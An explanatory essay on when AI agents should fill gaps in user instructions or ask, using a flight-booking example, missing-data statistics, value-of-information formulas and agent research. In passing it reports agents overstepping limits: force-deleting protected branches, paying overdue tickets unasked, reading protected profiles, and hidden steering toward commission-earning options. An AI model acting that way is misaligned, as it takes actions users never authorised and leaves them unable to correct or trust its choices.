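# When an AI Agent Should Fill Gaps in Its Instructions and When It Should Ask

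## What a gap in an instruction is and what an agent can do about it

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It can search websites, edit files, send messages and buy things for a user. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that software-writing agents run. The model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program. The software around the model, called the *harness*, runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the turn ends. The harness also gives the model its tools and manages its context (the text the model has to work from at each step).

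People rarely tell an agent everything it needs to know, so the agent must either supply what is missing or stop and ask. For example, a user might tell an agent with access to their calendar, email and saved credit card, "Book me a flight to Boston for Tuesday's meeting." The request gives the destination and the approximate day, but not the departure time, the budget, whether the user will check a bag, whether the ticket must be refundable, or whether the agent may pay for the ticket or should only find one.

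Each of these is a *gap*, something the agent needs in order to do what the user wants but which the instruction omits or leaves ambiguous. Whether a gap exists depends on what other information the agent has. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not single out the actions the user intended. For example, "Tuesday's meeting" is clear if the calendar has only one Tuesday meeting in Boston, but ambiguous if it has two.

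*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, built for puzzles with a single right answer. The answer counts as known only if it is the same in every state of affairs that fits the information so far. In the flight example, the travellers who might have typed that sentence with that calendar would not all want the same ticket, so gaps remain. The agent doesn't know the aircraft type either, but hardly any of those travellers would choose differently because of it, so it is not a gap. Gaps also depend on each other. If the meeting starts at 8 a.m., perhaps only Monday evening flights will do, which mostly settles the departure time.

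People leave details out of their instructions partly because including everything is impractical. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a user who wanted to specify every detail of a picture might need a prompt on the scale of its pixels. Good requests state what is essential and leave the rest implicit, and problems arise when people leave out something essential. Users may also lack the time or expertise to say more, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *AM-BENCH*, which presents a benchmark of 48 computer tasks, each rewritten with some information blurred or removed. Users also often can't know what information the model lacks. So when a user doesn't mention baggage, the agent can't tell from the request whether the user never checks a bag and thinks this obvious, doesn't care, or hasn't thought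 about it.

### Ambiguous and missing information

Information is ambiguous when the words allow more than one reading, as "Tuesday's meeting" does when there are two on the calendar. It is missing when the words don't mention it, as with the budget. Researchers use the term "underspecified" differently. Huang, Zhang and colleagues use it only for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate problem, while She and colleagues use it for any request that the context doesn't settle.

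The difference between ambiguity and missing information matters because it may affect whether the agent notices the gap. Huang, Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are in the request, whereas missing information leaves no trace. That is plausible when a request could refer to either of two meetings on the same day, but less so when its wording is vague. In *LHAW*, a method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to confident wrong assumptions, while removing the detail could make its absence easier to spot. A vague phrase may do more harm than none because an agent can mistake it for the detail it needs.

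### Goal, input and constraint gaps

A *goal gap* is missing information about the result the user wants. An agent booking a ticket may not know whether the user wants to arrive on Monday night or Tuesday morning, or whether they want a return ticket. Baggage and refundability are also part of the goal, because they affect which ticket the user would accept. In a software example from AM-BENCH, the complete instruction is to count the lines in a file and submit a single number. One altered version requests "a suitable summary" of the file, and another names the file without giving any task.

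An *input gap* concerns which objects or data to use. In the flight example, the agent might not know which of two meetings, which home airport or which credit card the user means. In an AM-BENCH task about sales figures, the complete request restricts the agent to one authoritative source, while the altered request refers only to the available sources, and the agent also has tools for reading archived and neighbouring data. Pu and colleagues put missing background knowledge in a separate category. Their example is "Send the report to the team", which doesn't identify the team. AM-BENCH combines the two categories, and in practice they are hard to tell apart.

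A *constraint gap* is missing information about what the agent is not allowed to do, such as a spending limit or a ban on charging the card. Pu and colleagues give the example "Book a reasonable flight", which sets no budget. In software, a user might ask an agent to delete stale branches (old side copies of a project's code) without mentioning that some of them are protected. Ji and colleagues note that an agent that force-deletes a protected branch has, in a sense, "done the task". Constraint gaps are easy to overlook because an agent can finish the task without the missing constraint, whereas work tends to stall without a goal or an input. AM-BENCH's test results support this.

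### What the agent can do

The agent can often look up the answer. The calendar may give the meeting's time and address, the employer's travel policy may cap the fare, and a past booking may show which airport the user flies from. If the answer is somewhere the agent is free to read, it should look there first, because this replaces a guess with a fact and takes none of the user's attention. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a set of instructions for the planning mode of its coding agent Codex, tells the agent to "explore first, ask second". At this stage, the agent may read files and run tests but may not edit the project. The prompt separates facts, which the agent can discover, from preferences and trade-offs, which it can't, and tells the agent to ask about preferences early.

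An agent that looks for the missing information may find only partial evidence. If a user took only hand luggage on five earlier trips, that suggests what they want for the sixth but doesn't settle it, so an agent that relies on it is already filling the gap. Looking can also break a rule the user never stated. In one AM-BENCH scheduling task, the complete request forbids the agent to open certain protected profiles. The version with the constraint missing drops that ban and invites the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. An agent that then reads a protected profile is scored as breaking a rule nobody gave it. This scoring is harsh, but an agent could break a real user's unspoken rules about private email in the same way.

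If looking fails, the agent can make a *silent fill*, which means it supplies the missing value and goes ahead without telling the user. For example, it buys the cheapest ticket, a non-refundable 6 a.m. departure with no checked bag, and reports only that the user has a flight. In a more drastic case described by She and colleagues, a user asks an agent to "handle" a request and the agent pays overdue tickets. Huang, Zhang and colleagues warn that an early assumption shapes every later step and may surface only in the final answer. An agent that picks the wrong meeting, for instance, will then pick the wrong flight and hotel.

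Filling a gap is not a fault in itself. OpenAI expects its models working as agents to fill in details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Users don't want to be asked about every small choice, such as a seat row. But an agent may fill a gap without noticing it, and the user can't tell from the result whether this happened. *How Specific Do I Need to Be? (2026)*, a study of AI research assistants, distinguishes agents that answer without noticing a gap from those that state an assumption or ask.

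With a *stated assumption*, the agent also supplies the value and goes ahead, but it tells the user what it assumed: "I booked the 6 a.m. flight, assuming you have no bag to check." The timing of this message matters a great deal, because the user can correct the agent while the booking can still be canceled for free. Once the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket, the message does little more than explain the choice.

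A *clarifying question* is a request to the user for missing information before the agent takes the step that depends on it. For example, before buying a ticket, an agent might ask, "Your meeting is at 10. Do you want to fly on Monday evening or early on Tuesday?" An agent can also combine questions with assumptions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes an example about a business trip to London. The assistant replies with a plan that assumes non-stop flights and a total budget of $4,000, and asks for corrections before it starts booking.

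The agent can also do the part that is clear and wait on the rest. It can find the flights that arrive in time, compare fares with and without a bag, perhaps reserve a seat if the airline allows a free hold, and leave the purchase until the user replies. This suits a user who is in a meeting and won't answer for an hour. Finally, the agent can decline. If it has no authority to pay and can't get it, it can hand the job back and explain why, which is better than presenting a list of flights as a booking.

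### The three costs

A question takes the user's time and attention. Pu and colleagues divide this *burden* into the interruption itself, the wait while work stops, and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. Two questions may be equally burdensome but differ in value. M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture will advertise furniture, the kind of wood in the table probably matters more than the food on it.

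*Error* is the damage a wrong guess does. A wrong seat makes the user less comfortable, a wrong non-refundable ticket costs the fare, and a flight that lands after the meeting has started defeats the purpose of the trip. OpenAI includes ticket purchases among the side effects an assistant should minimize.

The remaining problem is *hidden steering*, which occurs when an agent influences a user's outcome by filling in a value that the user did not know was a choice. Suppose two flights would suit the user equally well, and the booking site earns a commission on one of them. If the agent books that one without mentioning the other, it has made no error, but someone other than the user has made the choice. This can happen without anyone intending it, since an agent that always takes the first search result passes on whatever order the site uses.

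Each option trades these costs differently, as they might fall for the Boston flight:

| Option | Burden | Hidden steering | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look it up | None, if the agent already has access | Little, when the source holds a plain fact | Possible, if the record is out of date |
| Silent fill | None at first | Highest | Highest, and the user may discover it at the airport |
| Stated assumption | A line to read, perhaps a correction | Low, if the user reads the line | As likely as with a silent fill, but easier to catch |
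| Clarifying question | An interruption and a wait | Some, through the choices on offer | Low for the matter in question |
| Do the clear part, hold the rest | A decision later on | Some, through the shortlist | Low, though the fare may rise meanwhile |
| Decline | The whole job returns to the user | None | No wrong ticket, but perhaps no ticket |

An agent can still steer the user when it asks a question, because whoever writes the choices shapes the answer. Anthropic gives its Claude models a tool for asking users one to four multiple-choice questions at a time, each with two to four options. If an agent offers only two morning flights, it rules out Monday night unless the user thinks to object. The application's developer can reduce this problem by adding a free-text box. The developer can also leave the question tool out of the harness, and then the model can't use it, however uncertain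 it is.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

An agent may also stop to get the user's consent when it already knows what it would do next. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes this from stopping to fill a gap in the instructions. Claude may need to know which database to use for a new project, or it may need permission before it deletes files. The two situations are easy to confuse because the agent pauses to ask the user in both.

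*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps, sorts the situations in which an agent should contact the user by how many ways forward it has. If the agent is asked to return "the shirt I bought last week" and finds several shirts, it has several ways forward and needs information. If it has found the one right item to buy, but at a higher price than before, it has a single way forward and needs approval. If it has no way forward because the larger size is out of stock, it has to say so and ask what the user would like instead. On the Boston trip, the agent's messages in these three situations would be "Monday evening or Tuesday morning?", "The fare is now $640, shall I buy it?" and "Every flight that arrives in time is full."

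A user who approves a purchase has not necessarily chosen the details the agent filled in. A user who replies "Tuesday morning" has not agreed to pay $640. Clicking "approve" authorises a payment, but the user has chosen a non-refundable fare only if the request showed that the fare was non-refundable. A request that displays the time, baggage allowance and refund terms lets the user correct the agent's guesses. If it displays only a price, the user approves the purchase without seeing the other guesses.

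Evidence on whether an agent should fill a gap or ask comes from several fields. Statisticians have worked out when it is safe to estimate a missing value from the available data, and decision analysts have worked out how to estimate the value of an answer before asking for it. Contract law and AI developers' guidelines contain written rules, which show what the rule-makers wanted but not what agents do. Experiments on people measure how far a preset option shifts their choices, and experiments on AI systems measure what they fill in and when they stop. Records of deployed agents, including accidents, cover cases involving real money and files but lack the controls of an experiment.

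## When statistics allows a missing value to be filled in

When a survey respondent skips the question about income, or a patient misses a blood test, the table of results has an empty cell. An analyst can fill that cell with a value estimated from the data that are present, which statisticians call *imputation*. An agent does something similar when it assumes a traveller has no bag to check. Whether imputation is safe depends mostly on why the value is missing.

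Statisticians have worked out when a missing value in a table of data can be filled in. The definitions and proofs below are theirs. The flight requests are an invented example, and any comparison between a missing value and a detail the user left out is an analogy.

### Rubin's three cases

The theory starts with *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that causes data to go missing. Until then, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that values went missing totally at random.

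The complete data are all the values in a table with a row for each person and a column for each variable, including the values nobody recorded. A second table of the same shape, R, holds a 1 where a value is present and a 0 where it is missing. The *missingness mechanism* is the probability of that pattern given the complete data, P(R | observed, missing). There are three cases, which differ in what this probability depends on. The examples come from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, part of Stef van Buuren's online textbook on imputation.

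- **Missing completely at random:** P(R | observed, missing) = P(R). The data have no bearing on what is missing. A weighing scale runs out of batteries, and some weights are lost through bad luck.
- **Missing at random:** P(R | observed, missing) = P(R | observed). The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, but the analyst knows which surface each object stood on, and on any one surface the failures are a matter of luck.
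- **Missing not at random:** P(R | observed, missing) still depends on the missing values, whatever else the analyst has observed. The scale fails more often under heavy objects, so the lost weights tend to be high.

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since such values can follow a strong pattern as long as the analyst can see what drives it. Writers usually credit all three cases to Rubin, but Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that his 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random". It has a separate condition, "observed at random", which together with "missing at random" amounts to "missing completely at random".

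The second case matters because of what it does to the *likelihood*, the probability of what the analyst saw under each possible setting of the unknowns. Let θ describe the data (say, the share of travellers who need a bag) and ψ describe the missingness. The likelihood is a sum over all the values the empty cells might hold:

P(observed, R | θ, ψ) = Σ P(observed, missing | θ) × P(R | observed, missing, ψ)

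If the data are missing at random, the last factor is the same for every value the empty cells might hold, so it comes out of the sum:

P(observed, R | θ, ψ) = P(observed | θ) × P(R | observed, ψ)

Only the first factor contains θ, so the analyst can estimate θ from the observed data without a model of why the rest is missing. This also requires θ and ψ to be distinct, so that any value of one can occur with any value of the other. A Bayesian analyst also needs prior beliefs about the two to be independent. When both conditions hold, the mechanism is *ignorable*. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners take this word to mean they can forget that data are missing. The analyst can skip modelling the mechanism, but still has to use the observed data it depends on.

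They also separate two versions of the condition. Rubin's original covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred. A method that must perform well in repeated samples needs a stronger version, which covers every pattern that could have occurred. A developer who writes one filling rule for all future requests is closer to the second case.

### A thousand flight requests

Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests to book a flight and must choose a fare with or without a checked bag for each. Users mention baggage in 300 of the requests and not in the other 700.

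| | Requests | Need a checked bag | Don't need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention baggage | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Silent | 700 | 140 | 560 |
| All | 1,000 | 410 | 590 |

A developer who studies the 300 stated cases finds that 90% of those travellers need a bag. If the agent therefore fills in "bag" for the travellers who didn't say, it is wrong for 560 people, four times as many as the 140 it would get wrong by filling in "no bag".

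It fails because whether travellers mention a bag depends on whether they need one. Of the 410 travellers who need a bag, 34% say nothing about it, compared with 95% of the 590 who don't. If the developer knows nothing else about these travellers, the values are missing not at random.

The developer can't discover this from the requests, which show 270 travellers with a bag, 30 without and 700 blanks. In fact, 140 of the 700 silent travellers need a bag. If they were like the travellers who answered, 630 would need one. Then 900 travellers in total would need a bag and 100 wouldn't, and 70% of each group would have stayed silent, so the values would be missing completely at random. The developer would see the same 270, 30 and 700 in either case, and more requests of the same kind wouldn't show which figure is right.

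Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that for any fitted model in which values are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data exactly as well. They rewrite the original model as a product of three parts: how common each pattern of gaps is, how the observed values are distributed within each pattern, and how the missing values are distributed given the observed ones and the pattern. The third part comes entirely from the model's assumptions and can't be checked against the data. They replace it with the version that holds if values are missing at random, and show that exactly one such version exists. The new model makes different predictions about the missing values. An analyst can still test one case against the other within a chosen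 family of models, but the result depends on the choice of family, which the data alone can't justify.

They illustrate the proof with a survey that the Slovenian government used to prepare for the 1990 vote on independence, in which many people answered "don't know". Treating those answers as missing at random gave an estimate close to the final result, but this was known only after the vote. For the flight requests, the equivalent check would be to find out what the silent travellers brought to the airport, or to ask some of them.

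### What trip length adds

Now suppose the agent also knows how long each trip is, and the 1,000 requests divide like this:

| | Requests | Need a checked bag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long trip, mention baggage | 280 | 268 | 96% |
| Long trip, silent | 80 | 77 | 96% |
| Short trip, mention baggage | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Short trip, silent | 620 | 63 | 10% |

The totals are the same as before. On short trips, 97% of travellers say nothing, against 22% on long trips, and short-trip travellers are also far less likely to need a bag. But among travellers whose trips are the same length, those who say nothing need bags about as often as the others. The values are therefore missing at random given trip length, apart from rounding to whole travellers.

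The developer can now learn from the stated cases. Applying their rates to the requests that don't mention a bag gives an estimate of 139 bags, and the true figure is 140. If the agent fills in "bag" for long trips and "no bag" for short ones, it makes 66 mistakes (3 for long-trip travellers and 63 for short-trip ones), compared with 140 under the best single rule.

This is less secure than it looks. The 10% rate comes from only 20 people, two of whom needed a bag. If three had needed one, the estimate for silent short-trip travellers would rise from 62 bags to 93. The method also gives the right answer here because the example was built so that it would. A real developer could see that silence varies with trip length, which rules out the first case, but could not check whether silent short-trip travellers need bags as often as short-trip travellers who mention baggage.

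When values may be missing not at random, the textbook advises finding more data about why they are missing or trying out different assumptions. An agent can do the first by checking the calendar for the length and purpose of the trip. For the second, *Nonignorable missing data*, another part of van Buuren's textbook, recommends filling the gaps as if the values were missing at random, shifting the filled values by a plausible amount, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. If short-trip travellers who said nothing about bags needed one 20% or even 40% of the time, "no bag" would still be the better guess. The rate would have to pass 50% to reverse that, assuming both mistakes are equally bad, which they seldom are.

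### Why users stay silent

Trip length helped because it was related to the reason people said nothing. There are at least four such reasons.

The user may think the answer is obvious. Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) proposed that people in conversation expect each other to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (the maxim of quantity). Listeners can therefore draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. Someone taking skis on a one-night trip to Boston would mention them, so a user who says nothing about baggage probably has hand luggage. This also explains why the 300 stated cases were such a poor guide, since people tend to mention baggage when they have some.

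Grice's reasoning works only if the user has thought about baggage, knows the answer, and judges correctly what the agent can work out. The third condition is doubtful because what is obvious varies between people. A family moving abroad may think it obvious that they have six suitcases.

The user may also not have thought about a checked bag. Someone who rarely flies may not realise that the cheapest fare excludes one, so an agent can't infer from their silence that they want "the usual". But if the silence comes from inexperience and doesn't depend on whether they want a bag, the value may be close to missing at random once the agent knows how often they fly. The share of similar travellers who check a bag is then a fair guide.

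Rubin's theory doesn't fit a user who doesn't care, because it assumes that each empty cell has a true value that nobody recorded. *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses*, a paper on survey methods, objects that some questions don't apply to the person answering. In those cases, ordinary imputation replaces a valid non-answer with a guess at what the person would say if the question did apply. A traveller who doesn't care which row they sit in has no hidden preference for the agent to recover, so any row is correct, though whoever picks it could still be steering the traveller.

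Finally, the user may not know the answer yet. If they haven't decided what to pack, asking won't settle it, and the agent would do better to choose a fare that lets them add a bag later.

Evidence about surveys may not apply to gaps in a user's instructions. Van Buuren's textbook gives the example of opinion polls, where people with weaker opinions respond less often, so their answers are missing not at random. Those people saw the question and skipped it, whereas a user who types one sentence about Boston has not seen a question about baggage.

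A developer can avoid guessing why a detail is missing by treating its absence as information. *Missing Data Imputation for Prediction* shows in theory that, for inputs that are categories, filling in the most common value can't lead to consistent predictions, and it favours treating "missing" as a category of its own. Tests on synthetic and partly real data strongly support this, while tests on fully real data are inconclusive. For flights, the categories would be "bag", "no bag" and "not mentioned", and a system that used them could learn that only 20% of the last group need a bag. To learn this, it would need data on whether those travellers turned out to need a bag, which the requests alone don't provide.

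### Inferring wishes from how things were left

Users also leave evidence of what they want in their surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door. A vase is in the way, and Alice forgets to say that the robot shouldn't break it. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. Relatively few ways of moving around would have spared it, so she probably cares about it.

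Their algorithm infers what Alice values from the state in which the robot finds the room. For each set of values she might have, it calculates how she would probably have behaved over a certain number of past steps and how likely that behaviour was to leave the room in its present state. It then picks the values that make the present state most likely and adds them to the instruction, with a weight that sets how much the instruction counts.

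In small simulated rooms, the robot went around the vase. It also learned wishes that required action: when it found a toy train still running and one of two batteries gone, it inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and delivered the other battery. A simpler rule that penalised any change to the room did worse. In a room where the train moved by itself, a robot following that rule immediately broke the train to keep it in one place.

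The method failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about whether she did, and broke it. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because some of her possible routes then passed the vase. Its conclusions also depended on how long it assumed she had been acting. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice wants apples picked, but if the robot assumes she has had 100 steps to pick them, they suggest that she hardly cares.

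Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, because the robot knows exactly how its world works and the researchers chose in advance which features it could consider. They also doubt that a robot should act on every wish it infers, since it might do the inferred task and neglect the one Alice set. One alternative they suggest is for the robot to tell her about any conflict and ask what to do.

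The idea also applies, by analogy, to constraint gaps in software. If an old branch of a project has survived several clean-ups, its owner probably wants to keep it, and an agent told to delete stale branches should hesitate. But if nobody has ever cleaned up the project, the agent can infer as little from the branch's survival as from the survival of the vase Alice never went near.

### One filled value or several

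*Single imputation* puts one value in each empty cell and then treats the table as complete. If each cell gets the most likely value for its trip length, all 80 silent long-trip travellers get a bag and all 620 silent short-trip travellers get none. The completed table then shows 80 bags among the silent travellers, but the true number is 140. Another simple method repeats a patient's last recorded measurement after the patient drops out of a trial. Molenberghs and colleagues say that analysts should avoid such methods because they can cause severe bias. An agent does much the same when it copies the baggage choice from a user's last trip.

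*Multiple imputation*, which Rubin later developed, fills in the table several times. *Multiple imputation in a nutshell*, also from van Buuren's textbook, describes three steps:

1. The analyst makes several completed tables, drawing each missing value at random from a range of plausible ones. The recorded values are the same in every table, and the filled ones differ.
2. The analyst runs the same analysis on each table.
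3. The analyst combines the results into one estimate. Its margin of error includes both the usual uncertainty from sampling and the disagreement between the tables.

The disagreement between the tables shows how uncertain the filled values are. If a survey respondent can walk but didn't say whether they can get up from a chair, nearly every table will have "yes". If a person's height is missing and the analyst knows only that she is a woman, the filled-in height will vary widely from table to table. In the flight example, a short-trip traveller who didn't say whether they had a bag has one in about one table in ten, and the average number of bags across the tables is close to 139.

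An agent could borrow this idea by working out which ticket it would buy with a bag and which without. If the ticket is the same, the missing value doesn't matter and the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, the question is worth asking. An agent that assumes "no bag" at the start never makes this comparison. This is only an analogy, because multiple imputation was designed to produce accurate margins of error, and the statistical results don't show that it helps with decisions like this one.

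### Estimates about populations and guesses about one person

The analogy is weakest on what counts as a good fill. Statisticians impute values to get sound estimates about a population, and they don't need each value to be right. *Imputation is not prediction*, again from van Buuren's textbook, shows that these aims can conflict. In a simulation where the true values were known, filling each gap with its best prediction gave a typical error of 0.725, while drawing values at random around the prediction gave 1.025. Yet the best predictions made worse imputations, because using them meant treating the missing values as known. This biased the estimates and made the margins of error too narrow.

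The same thing happens with baggage. Drawing "bag" or "no bag" at random, at the rate for each trip length, gets the total about right but is wrong for roughly 119 of the 700 travellers who didn't say. Always choosing the more likely value is wrong for only 66, but gives a total of 80 bags when it should be 140. Random draws are therefore better for an airline planning its hold space, while an agent buying a ticket for one person should choose the more likely value, if the two mistakes are equally bad. The agent should use the spread of the random draws to measure its uncertainty.

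A method can also look accurate for the whole population but be badly wrong about the people with missing values. *Nonignorable missing data* gives an invented example in which about 12% of blood pressure readings are missing, mostly low ones. The recorded readings average 151.6, close to the true overall average of 150. But the missing readings average 138.6, so an analyst who assumed they were like the rest would overestimate their average by 13 points. An agent that fills gaps is always dealing with the people who left something out. Its mistakes for different people don't cancel out either, since a traveller who has to pay for a bag at the airport gains nothing from someone else's unused allowance.

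The agent can often ask the traveller, who may be waiting for a reply, whereas an analyst usually finds the empty cell after the respondent has gone. But even when it knows the trip length, the agent would have to question all 700 silent travellers to catch its 66 mistakes. The other 634 would only confirm its guess.

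## How to weigh the cost of a question against the cost of a wrong guess

Asking 700 travellers a question each in order to catch 66 mistakes is worthwhile if the mistakes would cost more in total than the questions. If each question takes $1 worth of attention, asking everyone costs $700, so the average mistake would have to cost more than about $10.60. An agent with a single traveller can make the same comparison before it asks.

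### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) describes a clairvoyant who can tell a decision-maker the truth about something uncertain. In Howard's example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing the lowest rival bid. The *value of information* is the company's expected profit if it learns the rival bid before choosing its own, minus its expected profit from the best bid it can make now. The company should pay the clairvoyant no more than this amount.

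For an agent, let θ be what the user wants and U(a, θ) be how well action a serves a user who wants θ. Then:

Value of information = E[max U(a, θ)] − max E[U(a, θ)]

Here "max" means choosing the best action, and E is the probability-weighted average over everything the user might want. In the first term, the agent learns θ and then picks the best action for it. In the second, it must pick one action to cover all the possibilities. The difference is zero if the same action is best whatever the user answers.

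The formula becomes much simpler when an instruction has only two readings. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability p, and a wrong guess costs L while a right one costs nothing. Without an answer, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is zero. If a question costs c, the agent should ask when:

p × L > c

The break-even chance of error is therefore c / L. If one mistake would be worse than the other, the best guess is the reading with the smaller expected loss, which may not be the more likely one.

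Suppose, for illustration, that an agent is booking a flight, a question takes $1 worth of the user's attention, and the ticket is refundable, so a wrong guess costs $10 to fix. At a 20% chance of error, guessing costs $2 on average, so the agent should ask. At 5%, guessing costs $0.50 on average, so the agent should fill the gap. If the ticket costs $400 and is non-refundable, the break-even point falls from 10% to 0.25%, and the agent should ask unless it expects to be wrong less than once in 400 bookings.

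### Noticing and undoing a wrong guess

A wrong guess does less damage if the user catches it while it can still be undone. If d is the chance that the user notices in time, then:

Loss from a wrong guess = d × (cost of undoing) + (1 − d) × (lasting loss)

Suppose the airline will cancel the $400 ticket for $10 on the day of purchase. If the agent states its assumption, the user has a 95% chance of noticing a mistake that day. If the agent says nothing, the chance is 60%, because the user may still read the airline's confirmation email. A wrong guess then costs an average of $29.50 if the agent states its assumption and $166 if it doesn't. At a 2% chance of error, the expected losses are $0.59 and $3.32. Reading the assumption also uses $0.20 worth of the user's attention. Stating the assumption therefore costs $0.79 in total, compared with $1 for asking and $3.32 for saying nothing.

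The ranking changes with the chance of error:

| Chance of error | Silent fill | Stated assumption | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.17 | $0.23 | $1.00 |
| 2% | $3.32 | $0.79 | $1.00 |
| 5% | $8.30 | $1.68 | $1.00 |

With these figures, filling the gap silently is cheapest when the chance of error is below about 0.15%, stating the assumption is cheapest from there to 2.7%, and asking is cheapest above that. But the result depends heavily on d. If users skim the message and catch only 80% of mistakes, stating the assumption at a 2% chance of error costs $1.96, more than asking does, so the agent should ask.

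Users who notice a mistake don't always explain it. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave 19 people facts that a planning agent lacked, such as when a driver had to be back. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a language model playing the user. The study's rules may have raised the 43% figure, since participants were supposed to answer only questions about specific objects. Even so, tests with simulated users probably make correction look easier than it is.

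Mistakes also become harder to undo the longer an agent waits to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues found in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) that information about a missing goal lost most of its value after the first tenth of a task.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Sometimes an agent can't tell whether the user wants anything done at all. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using patterns it had learned from about 1,000 sorted messages. Depending on the estimate, it drafted an appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

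Each of these has a good or bad result depending on what the user wanted. Here are some invented scores between 0 and 1:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting has an expected score of p, asking has 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing has 1 − 0.8p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 33%, asking is best between 33% and 78%, and acting is best above 78%. Asking always scores lower than a right guess but higher than a wrong one.

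The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on other work, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program should act with less certainty.

Horvitz also recommends limiting the harm from wrong guesses. When LookOut couldn't find a specific day in an email, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and let the user do the rest. For a flight, a changeable fare or a free hold on a seat lowers L in the same way, so the agent can fill more gaps without asking.

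### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that decides to ask may have several questions to choose from. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, give the example of someone who needs help with a computer running the Ubuntu operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer will help. Asking for the make of their wifi card is unlikely to help. Asking whether they have a specific version of Ubuntu on a specific type of processor will probably get "no" or "I do not know".

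Their model scores a question by how useful its answers are likely to be:

Score of question q = Σ P(answer | post, q) × U(post + answer)

U measures how much more complete the person's post would be with that answer added. Rao and Daumé trained and tested the model on about 77,000 posts from the StackExchange help forums, each paired with a reader's question and the reply. For 500 of the test posts, two experts each picked the best of ten candidate questions. The model's first choice matched one of their picks 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for a random order. The gain is modest, and the neural models no longer differed significantly once Rao and Daumé excluded the reader's original question. The score also has no term for the cost of asking or for how well a helper could do without the answer, so it can be used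 to rank questions but not to decide when to stop asking them.

A large gap in the agent's knowledge isn't always worth filling. In a candy-blending task from Tang and colleagues, the records contain an outdated price for glucose syrup. The true price cuts the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. The price of maltose, another ingredient, does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

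Some methods ignore this distinction and reward a question for reducing uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to ask questions whose answers make the user's true goal more probable in the model's own estimate. On simulated retail and airline tasks, this raised one agent's success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%. Reducing uncertainty is a reasonable substitute for value when most details of the goal affect the outcome, but it doesn't account for the stakes. An agent may be less certain about a user's seat preference than about their need for a refundable fare, but a wrong guess about the fare could cost the user $400.

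### Why uncertainty about the user's goal matters

The calculation so far assumes that the agent is trying to get the user what they want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized this assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which led to what researchers now call *assistance games*. In these games, a person and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. At the start, only the person knows what they want.

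An assistance game gives the machine a reason to ask about baggage, because buying the wrong ticket lowers the machine's reward as well as the user's. If the machine were rewarded for completing a booking instead, the question would only delay its reward. Even in an assistance game, a machine that is certain what the user wants sees no value in asking, even if it is wrong. For example, if it puts the chance of a checked bag at zero, it multiplies the $400 by zero and finds no reason to ask.

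*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to conversation. In its method, REVOIR, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights, and estimates how good the agent's next action would be. It makes a similar estimate for acting first and hearing the user's correction afterwards. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value after subtracting message costs.

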